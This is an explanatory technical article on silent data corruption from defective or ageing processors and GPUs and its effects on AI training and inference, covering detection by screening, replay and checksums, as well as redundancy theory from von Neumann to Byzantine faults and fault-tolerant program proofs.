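The number of defects that come from ageing is harder to determine. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs (the most common kind of AI accelerator) from ByteDance's training clusters. Testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the defects, and 40 percent appeared after about a year of service. Zheng and colleagues blame ageing rather than manufacturing, and the GPUs' vendor suggested that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

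They report that standard stress tests miss more than 60 percent of defective GPUs. Some of these devices may therefore have been defective from the start, so the dates alone do not prove ageing. Better evidence for ageing is that a GPU's error rate usually rose after its first errors. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also confirmed that some of the defective machines it studied were healthy at first, passing checks that they began to fail after use in training.

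If one processor in a thousand is defective, a robot with one processor has a 99.9 percent chance of having a sound one. At the same rate, a cluster of 16,384 accelerators, the size Meta used for Llama 3, would contain about 16 defective ones, and the chance of having none would be less than one in ten million. If testing reduced the rate to Alibaba's 0.35 per 10,000, the cluster would contain 0.57 defective devices on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 43 percent. Alibaba measured that rate on ordinary processors, so the estimate for accelerators only illustrates how much testing can help.

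### When a defective processor makes mistakes

Most defective processors calculate correctly most of the time. Of the 27 that Wang and colleagues studied closely, two probably had a faulty arctangent instruction, because every test program that used it could fail and all the others passed. Robots use the arctangent to calculate a direction from a position, so such a processor might run for months in an office computer without trouble but steer a robot wrongly on its first day. Both processors had the same design, which suggests that a second chip of that type would be a poor check on the first.

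Temperature also affects how often a defective processor produces errors. On another processor, one test failed only above 59 °C, which was within the permitted range. Days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors. One core produced errors only while the cores around it were busy, because they shared cooling. Another defective processor produced fewer errors after an update to the test software, and the engineers eventually realised that the new version was more efficient and generated less heat.

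Where errors occurred, their frequency ranged from about one every 100 minutes to hundreds a minute, depending on the processor and the test. An average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular machine's rate, as with Google's memory modules.

Whether a GPU makes an error can depend on the numbers it is processing. Zheng and colleagues found one GPU that multiplied matrices wrongly only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. They also tested four defective GPUs with several number formats. Three failed with 32-bit numbers and three with 64-bit numbers, but all four gave correct results with 16-bit numbers, perhaps because the circuits for the longer formats are bigger. This is mildly encouraging for neural networks, which do much of their multiplication in 16 bits, though four GPUs is a very small sample.

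### One flipped bit in a weight

Developers often store a neural network's weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. It has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. For ordinary numbers, the value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction ÷ 128).

A weight of 0.5 has the sign bit 0, the exponent 126 and the fraction 0, which gives 2⁻¹ × 1.

| Flipped bit | Sign, exponent, fraction | Value |
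|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | 0.5039 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1 |
| Sign bit | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

A range check rejects values outside chosen limits, for example any weight above 10 or below −10. It catches a bit flip that changes a weight of 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸, but misses one that changes it to −0.5, because that is also an ordinary weight. Of the 16 possible single-bit flips in this weight, only the one in the highest exponent bit produces a value outside the limits.

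The same flip in a weight of 1.5 gives an exponent of 255, which the format reserves for special cases. The weight becomes NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result such as 0 ÷ 0. A NaN is easy to notice, but nearly every calculation that uses one gives another, so a single NaN can spread through a whole network.

Many errors disappear before they reach the output, which engineers call masking. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products, and in many networks it replaces a negative sum with 0. Take a neuron with weights 0.5 and −3. For the inputs 2 and 1, the sum is

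0.5 × 2 − 3 × 1 = −2,

and the output is 0. If the sign of the first weight flips, the sum becomes −4 and the output is still 0, so the network has masked the error. For the inputs 2 and 0.1, the right output is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. With the flipped sign the sum is −1.3 and the output is 0. The same wrong bit is harmless for one input and harmful for another.

In a language model, an error can also be masked at the last step, when the model chooses a token (a word or part of a word). The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and, in the simplest case, outputs the token with the highest score. A small error changes the output only if another token's score is close to the highest. A flipped sign in one of billions of weights is a much smaller change than a flipped sign in an AI's whole objective.

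The table gives all 16 bits equal weight, but real defects affect some bits more than others. In the defective processors that Wang and colleagues studied, floating-point errors mostly affected fraction bits. For 64-bit numbers, 99.9 percent of the errors changed the value by less than 0.02 percent, and for 32-bit numbers about 80 percent changed it by less than 5 percent. A range check would miss nearly all of these errors. Errors in 32-bit whole numbers were worse, and about 40 percent of them changed the value by more than 100 percent. In a robot that stores its steering commands as whole numbers, a defective processor may therefore do more harm by corrupting those commands than by corrupting the neural network's calculations.

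### Faults injected into language models

Natural errors are too rare for most experiments, so researchers inject them by flipping bits, then compare the output with that of an undisturbed run. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) distinguishes three places for the flip: a network's weights and intermediate values, the GPU's instructions, and its registers and other small components. Most earlier studies of neural networks flipped bits in the weights and intermediate values. That method is simple, but it leaves out errors in the surrounding work, such as calculating the next weight's location in memory. Such an error may crash the program or make it fetch a completely different set of numbers.

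The model can mask an injected fault, the program can stop with an error, or the output can silently change. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* counts any changed token as silent corruption. This is easy to measure, but it counts a change from "big" to "large" in a summary the same as a wrong dose in a medical answer, so the resulting corruption rate overstates the harm. The definition makes more sense for a model that writes program code or robot commands, where most changed tokens matter.

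The timing of an error also matters. A model generates each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, so an error that changes the third word of an answer can also change every word after it. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduces LLMFI, a tool that injects several patterns of faults into open-weight language models and lets researchers choose where in the model and at which stage of its work the faults occur.

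Ma and colleagues warn that simulated corruption may differ from corruption in production, and Wang and colleagues found two differences. Injection studies often assume that every bit is equally likely to flip and that flips are independent, but a given defect tends to flip the same positions repeatedly, sometimes several at once. Experiments with random flips are therefore a better guide to the effects of cosmic rays than to those of defective chips, which appear to be the more common problem.

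### Wrong gradients in training

During inference, when a trained model answers requests, a wrong intermediate value normally affects only one answer, because the next request starts again from the stored weights. A defective accelerator can still corrupt many answers, and Meta notes that these may reach thousands of users, but replacing the device ends the problem.

Training changes the weights themselves. In its simplest form, the program calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how much the network's error would rise if the weight rose slightly. It then subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weight. Large training runs split the examples among many accelerators and average their gradients. Suppose 1,000 accelerators should each find a gradient of 0.02 for some weight, and a defective one delivers 50. The average is

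(999 × 0.02 + 50) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.07.

If the program subtracts a tenth of the gradient, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.493 instead of 0.498. All 1,000 accelerators now store 0.493 and start the next step from that value, so removing the defective device does not restore the weight.

After an error corrupts a weight, later training steps calculate new gradients from it and may push it back toward its correct value, so some engineers consider training resilient to such errors. Meta thinks this is true only of a limited subset of them. It describes two common forms of damage. In one, a NaN spreads from one accelerator to the whole cluster and halts it. In the other, a gradient is wrong but plausible in size, so training continues and can seem to progress for weeks or months before anyone notices that the model is no longer improving.

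Ma and colleagues measured how real hardware defects affect training. They paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. The software fixed the order of all operations, so healthy machines produced identical results and any difference came from a defect. In one experiment, they replaced the defective machine's results with the correct ones after each block of the network to see where new errors arose. In another, they corrected the weights after each training step to isolate the error in a single gradient.

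Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in the block-by-block test. The worst got nearly 3 percent of the values wrong in one type of calculation, while the best got fewer than one in 100 trillion wrong. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than a trillion, but the absolute error may have been small, since the right value may have been almost zero. The gradient as a whole was never off by more than about 5 percent.

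Without these corrections, the loss, which measures prediction error, stayed close to the healthy machine's during initial training, but the weights drifted apart. In fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, most defective machines produced models about as good as those from healthy ones. But on some machines the loss spiked, and in some cases the weights became useless.

The drift may be harmless. Shuffling the training examples differently also leads to different weights with a similar loss, and developers do not consider the result damaged. But the loss is an average over a lot of text, so it could hide damage to an ability that little of the text requires. The sample is also biased towards defects that tests can detect, because Ma and colleagues chose machines that had failed such tests.

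Deliberately introduced errors have had similar effects. Zheng and colleagues changed a random 10 percent of the values in a training run by 1 percent or 10 percent. The loss initially differed from that of an undisturbed run by less than 5 percent, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied intermittent corruption in Llama models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. They observed NaNs, brief spikes in the loss and lasting changes to the weights. Their method of detecting suspicious updates and recomputing the latest training step worked well in these experiments, but it might work less well on a device that makes the same mistake whenever it processes the same numbers. The largest Llama 3 model also has about 300 times as many weights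 as the largest model they tested.

### Errors in long training runs

The best-known early figures come from Google and Meta. Ma and colleagues cite Google's estimate of one silent corruption every week or two during the training of its Gemini models. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every nine days. Spread over 16,384 accelerators, that is about 280 FIT per device. Uncorrectable memory errors stopped the same training run 72 times, so silent corruption was a fairly small part of the trouble Meta's engineers saw. But they could count only the cases in which someone noticed a problem.

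ByteDance's engineers often mistook defective GPUs for software bugs. In one case, they ran the same training ten times from the same saved state. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the next two. It spiked again in four later runs, but at different steps. A software bug would usually cause a spike at the same step each time, so they suspected the hardware, stopped the training, and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

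In another case, a defective GPU corrupted the program's count of how many items of data to send to each part of the network. The program kept running until a later instruction failed because two tables had different sizes. The error message pointed to that instruction, although the instruction was correct. Zheng and colleagues write that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a bug in such cases, and consider the hardware only after ruling out everything else.

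Repeating the training to find the defect takes little computing when the error shows up every time and a great deal when it is rare. If one repetition in a hundred shows the error, the search takes an estimated 2.9 percent as much computing as the whole training run. If only one in 10,000 does, it takes an estimated 2.9 times as much as the training run, and starting again on new machines might well take less.

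### Screening machines

The most direct defence is to test machines and remove the bad ones. Meta runs thorough tests while a machine is out of service for maintenance, and short tests, lasting from milliseconds to seconds, alongside normal work. The short tests found 70 percent of corruptions within 15 days, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale*. Only the thorough tests could find the rest. Machines had the thorough tests about once every six months at the time, and Meta now reports running them every 45 to 60 days. Meta (2022) recommends that operators of large fleets use both kinds of test.

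Meta also looks for patterns in the crashes of ordinary programs. If unrelated programs keep failing on one core, the core is probably the cause. This method takes no test time, and Meta says it outperforms testing by 41 percent.

Alibaba's tests took 10.55 hours per machine every three months, or about 0.5 percent of the machine's time. In one part of the fleet, with tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 test programs never found an error. Wang and colleagues designed a system called Farron that heats the processor first and spends most of its time on the programs that have found errors before. A round took about an hour and found more of the known errors than Alibaba's tests did. For defects that appear only at high temperatures, Farron slows the processor down when it gets too hot. In trials, these slowdowns took less than a second per hour.

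Screening works less well for GPUs in AI training, if ByteDance's experience is typical. The usual tests repeat large matrix multiplications, which stress the chip but may never use the operations and numbers that trigger a defect. ECC error counts, temperatures and clock speeds did not distinguish defective GPUs from healthy ones either.

### Replaying the training

ByteDance therefore repeats the actual training steps that went wrong and compares the results from different GPUs. This only works if healthy GPUs produce identical results, which they normally do not, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In bfloat16, numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. Using a fixed order of operations removes these differences, and it slowed ByteDance's training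 by less than 0.01 percent.

The cost then depends on how often the program compares results. Zheng and colleagues measured three options. (A kernel is a small GPU program that performs one operation.)

| Point of comparison | Slowdown | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| When GPUs exchange data | 4.3% | 5.65% |
| After each layer of the network | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| After each kernel | 683.9% | 73.8% |

Comparing results when GPUs exchange data can show which GPU is faulty but not which operation failed. Inspecting the computation more closely can make the defect harder to find. On two GPUs, recording the intermediate values lowered the error rate, probably because it changed the timing.

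The system SDCHunter replays training to find faulty GPUs. It divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data, and compares their results at a few points, which slows the replay by about 3 percent. Once it has narrowed the fault down to a small group of GPUs, it compares their results in more detail while training resumes elsewhere. ByteDance has used it in 40 incidents and says that diagnosis now takes less than an hour instead of days. However, the replay starts only after a crash or an odd-looking loss, so it does not catch errors that change the weights without any visible sign.

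Meta describes a method that repeats training steps at random on spare "shadow" machines, without waiting for signs of an error, and stops the affected machines if the results differ. This requires extra machines, more data traffic and considerable changes to the training software.

### Checksums on matrix products

A program can check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Take a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and multiply it by one with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). For the check, add up the columns of the first matrix, which gives (4, 6), and multiply this single row by the second matrix:

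(4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8) = (62, 72).

These must be the column sums of the product, and they are, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If a defective circuit had produced 47 instead of 43, the first column would add up to 66 instead of 62, which would reveal the error. The same check on the rows would show that the error is in the second row, and the program could then correct it by subtracting 4.

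Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the column check takes about 17 million, or 0.02 percent as many. The program also has to add up the columns and move the data, but the check still takes far less work than multiplying the matrices a second time.

Because of rounding, the two sums never agree exactly in floating-point arithmetic, so the program has to allow small differences and will miss errors of that size. The check also covers only the matrix multiplication, and in ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs, the first error appeared in a plain matrix multiplication in only four cases. Other operations on the list, such as attention, also contain matrix products, but counting, averaging and moving data need different checks.

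Developers disagree about how useful such methods are. Meta calls fault tolerance built into the algorithm a robust approach with little overhead, although the results it cites come from training on CPUs. Zheng and colleagues consider self-checking matrix multiplication ineffective for large language models because the software is so complex and the models mask errors so well. Their objection mainly concerns finding every defective device. The checksum still seems worthwhile because it can catch large errors in matrix multiplication, the most common operation, with little extra computation.

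### Checks on a model in use

During inference, a monitor can learn the usual range of each neuron's output and raise an alarm when a value falls outside it. Meta considers the overhead of constant monitoring too high and suggests checking a sample. Suppose a defective device corrupts one output in 1,000, and the monitor checks one output in 100 and detects every corrupted output it checks. On average, the device will produce about 100,000 outputs, about 100 of them wrong, before the monitor finds the defect. A data centre can tolerate that if it finds and replaces the device, but a robot that makes ten decisions a second would run for nearly three hours before the monitor found the defect, and would act on the wrong outputs in that time.

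## Redundancy and how far it lowers the failure rate

A robot can run every calculation on several computers and compare the results before it acts, because it cannot wait hours for a spot check to find a defective processor. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how accurate such a machine can be if each of its parts sometimes fails. He presented the work in lectures at Caltech in January 1952 and published it in 1956.

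Without correction, errors pile up until the output is worthless. One of his examples is a circuit that stores a bit by sending it round a loop, with a probability ε of inverting it on each trip. After s trips the bit is right with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ.

For ε = 0.005, that is 68 percent after 100 trips and 50.3 percent after 500, which is barely better than chance.

### Three copies and a vote

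His basic remedy was to feed the same data to several identical machines and accept the majority's answer. Suppose there are three machines, and each gets a calculation wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A particular pair is wrong while the third machine is right with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. All three are wrong with probability p³. The vote therefore fails with probability

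3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 10⁻³ this is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, or one wrong answer in 330,000 calculations instead of one in 1,000. The formula slightly overestimates the rate of wrong answers, because two wrong machines may give different answers, and the voter can then raise an alarm.

Two machines can detect that their results differ but cannot tell which result is wrong, which is enough where stopping is safe. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a railway system in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. Adding a third machine allows a majority vote, so the system can keep running. Using three machines costs far more than ECC, but it also catches a processor's calculation errors.

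Engineers can repeat the trick by building three such trios and voting on their outputs. For small p, each level turns a failure probability p into about 3p². Multiplying both sides by 3 shows that 3p becomes (3p)², so every level squares that quantity. After k levels the failure probability is about

(1/3)(3p)^(2ᵏ).

| Levels (k) | Copies | Failure probability for p = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
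| 2 | 9 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 3 | 27 | 2.2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 4 | 81 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| 5 | 243 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸² |

Five levels would beat even a target of 10⁻⁶⁴. A real machine is unlikely to match the lower rows, because the table assumes perfect voters and independent failures.

### Voters that fail

If the final voter errs with probability v, the total failure probability is roughly v + 3p². A voter with v = 10⁻⁵ raises the failure probability in the first row from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Adding further levels of copies below it can't bring the total under 10⁻⁵ because, as von Neumann pointed out, a machine whose answer comes from one last component cannot be more reliable than that component. A voter as error-prone as the computers it checks makes the system slightly worse than a single computer, so the voter should be much simpler than the copies.

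He then let every component fail with probability ε, including the voters. If each of a voter's three inputs is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, its output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If voters fail 1 percent of the time and their inputs are wrong 20 percent of the time, one round of voting lowers the error rate to 11 percent, and three more rounds lower it to 4.4, 1.6 and 1.1 percent. It settles just above the voters' own failure rate. If the voters fail 20 percent of the time, voting raises the error rate instead. An initial rate of 10 percent rises to 22, 27 and 31 percent over three rounds and keeps rising towards 50 percent, where the output carries no information.

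The dividing line is ε = 1/6, or about 17 percent. When the error rate is close to ½, a perfect vote multiplies its distance from ½ by 1.5, and the voter's own errors multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The vote gains ground only if

1.5 × (1 − 2ε) > 1,

which requires ε < 1/6.

A computer has to calculate as well as vote, and its calculating parts also add errors. Von Neumann's first complete construction needed ε below 0.73 percent and roughly tripled the number of components for every step in the longest chain of operations. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many components, which he compared with the number of electrons in the universe.

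His better method, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same bit. The bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93 percent of its wires carry a 1, as a 0 if at most 7 percent do, and as a malfunction otherwise. The machine performs each operation N times in parallel, on corresponding wires of the input bundles. Errors from two bundles can add up in the output, so another layer of components has to reduce them.

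In the version that uses majority votes, this layer splits every wire into three, shuffles the wires and takes a vote in each new group of three. If 20 percent of the wires are wrong, perfect voters reduce the share to about 10 percent, and a second layer reduces it to 3 percent. Without the shuffling, three copies of the same wrong wire could end up in one group and make its vote wrong.

For the components he analysed, multiplexing works only if ε is below 1.07 percent. At ε = 0.5 percent, an operation malfunctions with a probability of about 3 percent for bundles of 1,000 wires, 6 × 10⁻⁶ for 5,000 and 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ for 20,000. (These are an editor's corrected values; the original values were up to about three times lower.) The reliability of the last component no longer limits that of the machine, because the result stays spread over thousands of wires. Whatever finally acts on the whole bundle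 only has to distinguish 93 percent of the wires being active from 7 percent.

Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical with the technology of the time. A modern processor performs billions of operations a second and could not run a program if its gates failed in 0.5 percent of them. The failure rates of working computers are so far below the thresholds that three or four copies can be useful where von Neumann needed thousands.

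### Limits that apply to every method

The limit of 1/6 was for one method of correcting errors, and a better method might have had a higher limit. Most later results concern "formulas", circuits in which each gate sends its output to only one other gate. (A gate calculates one bit from a few input bits.) In *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, Pippenger (1988) proved that every method for formulas has a limit strictly below ½, whatever the types of gate and however they are connected. For gates with three inputs, he showed that the limit is at most 1/3.

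This does not contradict the theory of communication, in which messages can get through a noisy channel at any error rate below ½. Pippenger explained that the theory allows unlimited, error-free computing at both ends of the channel. In a noisy computer, the components that correct errors also make them.

Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, showed that von Neumann's 1/6 is the exact limit for formulas with three-input gates. Every function can be computed reliably below that failure rate, but not at or above it. The result below the limit requires gates that are "reliably unreliable", meaning that they fail with exactly the stated probability, ε. A gate that sometimes fails less often can disrupt a design that relies on errors cancelling out. If ε is only an upper bound on the failure rate, the limit lies between 8.4 percent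 and 1/6.

*Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) proves that the limit for formulas built from two-input gates is about 8.9 percent, and conjectures that the same limit holds for general circuits, in which several gates can share one result. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) cites a general limit of about 21 percent for three-input gates, higher than the 17 percent at which majority voting fails.

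Reliability also takes far fewer extra gates than tripling at every step would suggest. *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, 1985) compares the number of noisy gates that a function requires with the number of perfect ones. In a certain sense, "almost all" functions need only a constant factor more. The factor never has to grow faster than the logarithm of the circuit's size. *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks with Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis) proves that it has to grow that fast for parity, the function that computes whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. A constant factor can still be large, so these results are more useful for predicting how the number of gates grows than for estimating how many a particular machine needs.

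Correction also takes time. Hajek and Weller estimated that when gates fail once in 1,000 operations, von Neumann's approach uses about 31 percent of a circuit's layers for correction. The best proven minimum was only about 0.2 percent, so they could not say how much of that delay was avoidable.

### Three computers without repair

In these calculations a component that errs once is as likely as any other to work correctly the next time. That suits soft errors, but a computer that breaks down stays broken. Suppose that each of three computers breaks down at a constant rate λ. The three rates add up, so the first breakdown comes after 1/(3λ) on average. The other two computers last another 1/(2λ) on average before one of them breaks down, and then there is no longer a working majority. The mean life of the trio is

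1/(3λ) + 1/(2λ) = 5/(6λ),

which is only five-sixths of the mean life of a single computer. After the first breakdown, the trio needs both remaining computers, and a pair in which both must work fails twice as often as one computer alone.

Three computers are still much better than one on a short mission. One computer survives for a time t with probability R = exp(−λt), and at least two of three survive with probability 3R² − 2R³. At λ = 10⁻⁵ breakdowns an hour, the rate of the ordinary host in earlier examples, a single computer has a 1 percent chance of breaking down within 1,000 hours, while the trio has a 0.03 percent chance of losing its majority. The advantage disappears when R falls to ½, after about 69,000 hours, or nearly eight years.

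Repair changes the picture completely. Among three such computers, a breakdown occurs about every 33,000 hours. If replacing the broken one takes 24 hours, the chance that another breaks down in the meantime is

2 × 10⁻⁵ × 24 = 4.8 × 10⁻⁴,

or about one in 2,100. The trio then loses its majority about once in 69 million hours, or 7,900 years. This works only if the maintenance crew knows about the first breakdown. A vote hides it by continuing to give right answers, so the voter also has to report which computer it overruled. After a soft error no one needs to replace anything, but the affected computer may still hold wrong values in memory and has to copy the right ones from the other two.

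### Failures that hit every copy

Von Neumann assumed that components fail independently, and conceded that dependent failures would be "a good deal more realistic". The assumption matters a great deal. Suppose that each copy still fails with probability 10⁻³, but that 1 percent of those failures are common-cause failures, which hit all copies at once. These alone contribute

0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵,

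more than three times the 3 × 10⁻⁶ from independent failures. The total for three copies is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. With 243 copies it is still 10⁻⁵, not 6 × 10⁻⁸². If 1 percent of failures are shared, no number of copies can make the system more than 100 times as reliable as a single one.

Common-cause failures matter relatively more as components improve. With three copies, they outweigh independent failures once their share exceeds about 3p, which is 0.3 percent for p = 10⁻³ but only three in a million for p = 10⁻⁶. Showing that the share is below three in a million is difficult because it would take a record of millions of failures.

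Redundant copies can fail together if they share a power supply, a hot compartment or a defective chip design. The two Alibaba processors with arctangent errors probably shared a defective design. Knight and Leveson cite an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Designers can give each copy its own power supply, place the copies apart and use different models of chip, but each measure addresses only the causes they have thought of. The assumption that copies fail independently does not hold for deliberately induced faults, because an attacker can target every copy at once.

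### The same bug in every copy

Voting among identical copies of a program protects only against faults in the machines that run them. If a bug makes one of three valve controllers open the valve at the wrong moment, the other two do the same, so the vote doesn't catch the error.

One possible solution is N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from the same specification and a voter compares the results. The method was popular because redundancy had worked well for hardware. But hardware components that wear out tend to fail at different times, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy does not automatically bring a similar benefit for design faults.

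Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence directly. They had 27 students each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and all worked separately. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

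Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is harmless in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0 and 1 degree differ by only 0.00015, so a comparison with limited precision can treat different angles as equal. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, accounted for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher is an unlikely explanation. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a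 problem are harder than others, and that the faults that survive testing tend to be the ones people commonly make.

Their published counts can also be used to estimate how much voting would have helped. An average program failed in about 700 of the million tests. With three programs picked at random, at least two would have failed on the same test about 37 times, compared with about one if failures were independent. Voting among three different versions would therefore have reduced failures by a factor of about 19, far less than if failures were independent. This estimate counts a program as failing if any of its 241 intermediate or final results was wrong, so a vote on the launch decision alone might have done better.

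It is unclear whether that benefit justifies writing a program three times. Six of the programs had no failures, so the extra effort might do more good in testing one version and proving it correct. But nobody knew beforehand which six those would be.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment had led them to reject the assumption that versions fail independently, but only for one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They left open whether the result extends to other problems. They advised against relying on the method where lives are at stake until there was more evidence, but they did not say that it never works.

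### Byzantine faults

A vote among computers also assumes that they start from the same inputs. A broken part can send different values to different computers, which engineers call a Byzantine fault. If a sensor's output voltage is stuck halfway between 0 and 1, for example, one computer may read a 0 and another a 1. Each then calculates correctly from what it received, but the results differ.

The computers therefore have to agree on the input before they calculate. All healthy computers must adopt the same value, and if the sender is healthy, that value must be the one it sent.

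With three parts, a single Byzantine fault can make this impossible. Suppose a sensor unit S sends "stop" or "go" to computers A and B, which then tell each other what they received. A receives "go" from S, but B reports that it received "stop". If B is faulty and S is healthy, A must adopt "go". But A would see the same messages if S were faulty and had sent "go" to A and "stop" to B. Since A can't tell these cases apart, it has to adopt "go" in both. In the second case, B has received "stop" from S and a report of "go" from A, so by the same reasoning it has to adopt "stop", and the two healthy computers disagree.

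A fourth part, computer C, solves the problem. Each computer now has three values, one from S and one from each of the other two computers, and takes the majority. If S is faulty and sends "go" to two computers and "stop" to the third, all three computers end up with the same three values and the same majority. If C is faulty and S sends "go", A gets "go" from both S and B, so nothing C sends can change the result.

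In general, tolerating f Byzantine faults takes 3f + 1 parts. With only 3f, we can divide them into three groups of f and treat the groups like S, A and B. All the parts in any one group might be faulty, so the same contradiction appears. An ordinary majority vote needs only 2f + 1 copies, so a system that must survive two Byzantine faults needs seven parts instead of five.

The requirement is weaker if the parts can sign their messages with signatures that a faulty part cannot forge. B could then claim to have received "stop" only by showing a "stop" signed by S, and two conflicting messages signed by S would prove that S is the faulty part.

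## Proofs that take hardware faults into account

Redundancy helps only if the software uses it correctly. Suppose a programmer writes every calculation twice so that the program can compare the results. An optimizing compiler may remove one of the two calculations, and the comparison will then always succeed. A proof can rule out such mistakes, but an ordinary proof assumes that a stored value changes only when the program changes it. Some researchers have therefore used machine models in which a value can also change without the program changing it, so that their theorems cover runs in which this happens.

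A proof that accounts for hardware faults depends on a fault model, an assumption about which faults can occur and how many can occur at once. Depending on the method, the proof may show that the program detects a fault and stops, gives the right result with at least a stated probability, or returns to normal after a while.

### Detecting a single fault

Perry, Mackey and colleagues (2007) complained in *Fault-tolerant Typed Assembly Language* that published software methods against soft errors lacked rigorous proofs and "may not actually work". They designed an idealised processor and a method of proving that programs for it withstand a fault.

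The model allows one fault per run. At any moment, the fault can replace the value in one register, a small store where the processor keeps a number it is working on, with any other value. The model therefore covers several flipped bits in the same register. It also covers a wrong sum, which has the same effect as a correct sum followed by a fault in the register that receives it. It leaves out faults in main memory and in the program's instructions, on the grounds that error-correcting codes (ECC) can protect both.

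The program does all its work twice, in a "green" and a "blue" computation that share no registers' values. To store the number 5 at address 256, it takes these steps:

1. The green computation loads 5 and 256 into registers.
2. A green store instruction puts the pair in a queue. Nothing reaches memory yet.
3. The blue computation loads its own 5 and 256.
4. A blue store instruction compares its pair with the one in the queue. If they match, the processor writes 5 to address 256, and otherwise it signals a fault.

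If a flipped bit turns the green 5 into 4,101, the pairs differ and nothing reaches memory. The queue is needed because a fault could occur between an ordinary check and an ordinary store. Jumps to another part of the program work the same way, since both computations must produce the same destination.

A compiler could defeat this protection by using the green registers for the blue store as well, which saves two instructions. The program would still work correctly on hardware without faults, so normal tests would not reveal the problem. But a fault in one of the shared registers would corrupt both pairs in the same way, so the comparison would still pass.

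Perry and colleagues prevent this with a type system, a set of rules that software can check without running the program. Each value's type records its colour, the kind of data it is, and what it should equal if no fault has occurred. The rules forbid blue values from depending on green ones and vice versa, and they require every store and jump to use both colours. The compiler's shortcut breaks these rules, so the checker rejects the program.

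The theorem is that if a program passes the checker and at most one fault occurs, an output device never receives a corrupt value. The program either produces the same sequence of outputs as a fault-free run or stops partway through it with a fault signal. This holds because one fault can spread through the values of one colour but cannot reach the other, and every output needs values of both colours. Another theorem rules out fault signals when no fault has occurred. In simulations, protected programs took 34 percent longer than unprotected ones. The slowdown is well below 100 percent because a processor can often work on instructions from both computations at the same time.

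Perry and colleagues guarantee fault detection but leave recovery to other methods. Elsman (2007) describes an earlier system by Walker and colleagues that runs the basic operations three times and takes majority votes on the results, so that a program finishes correctly despite one fault.

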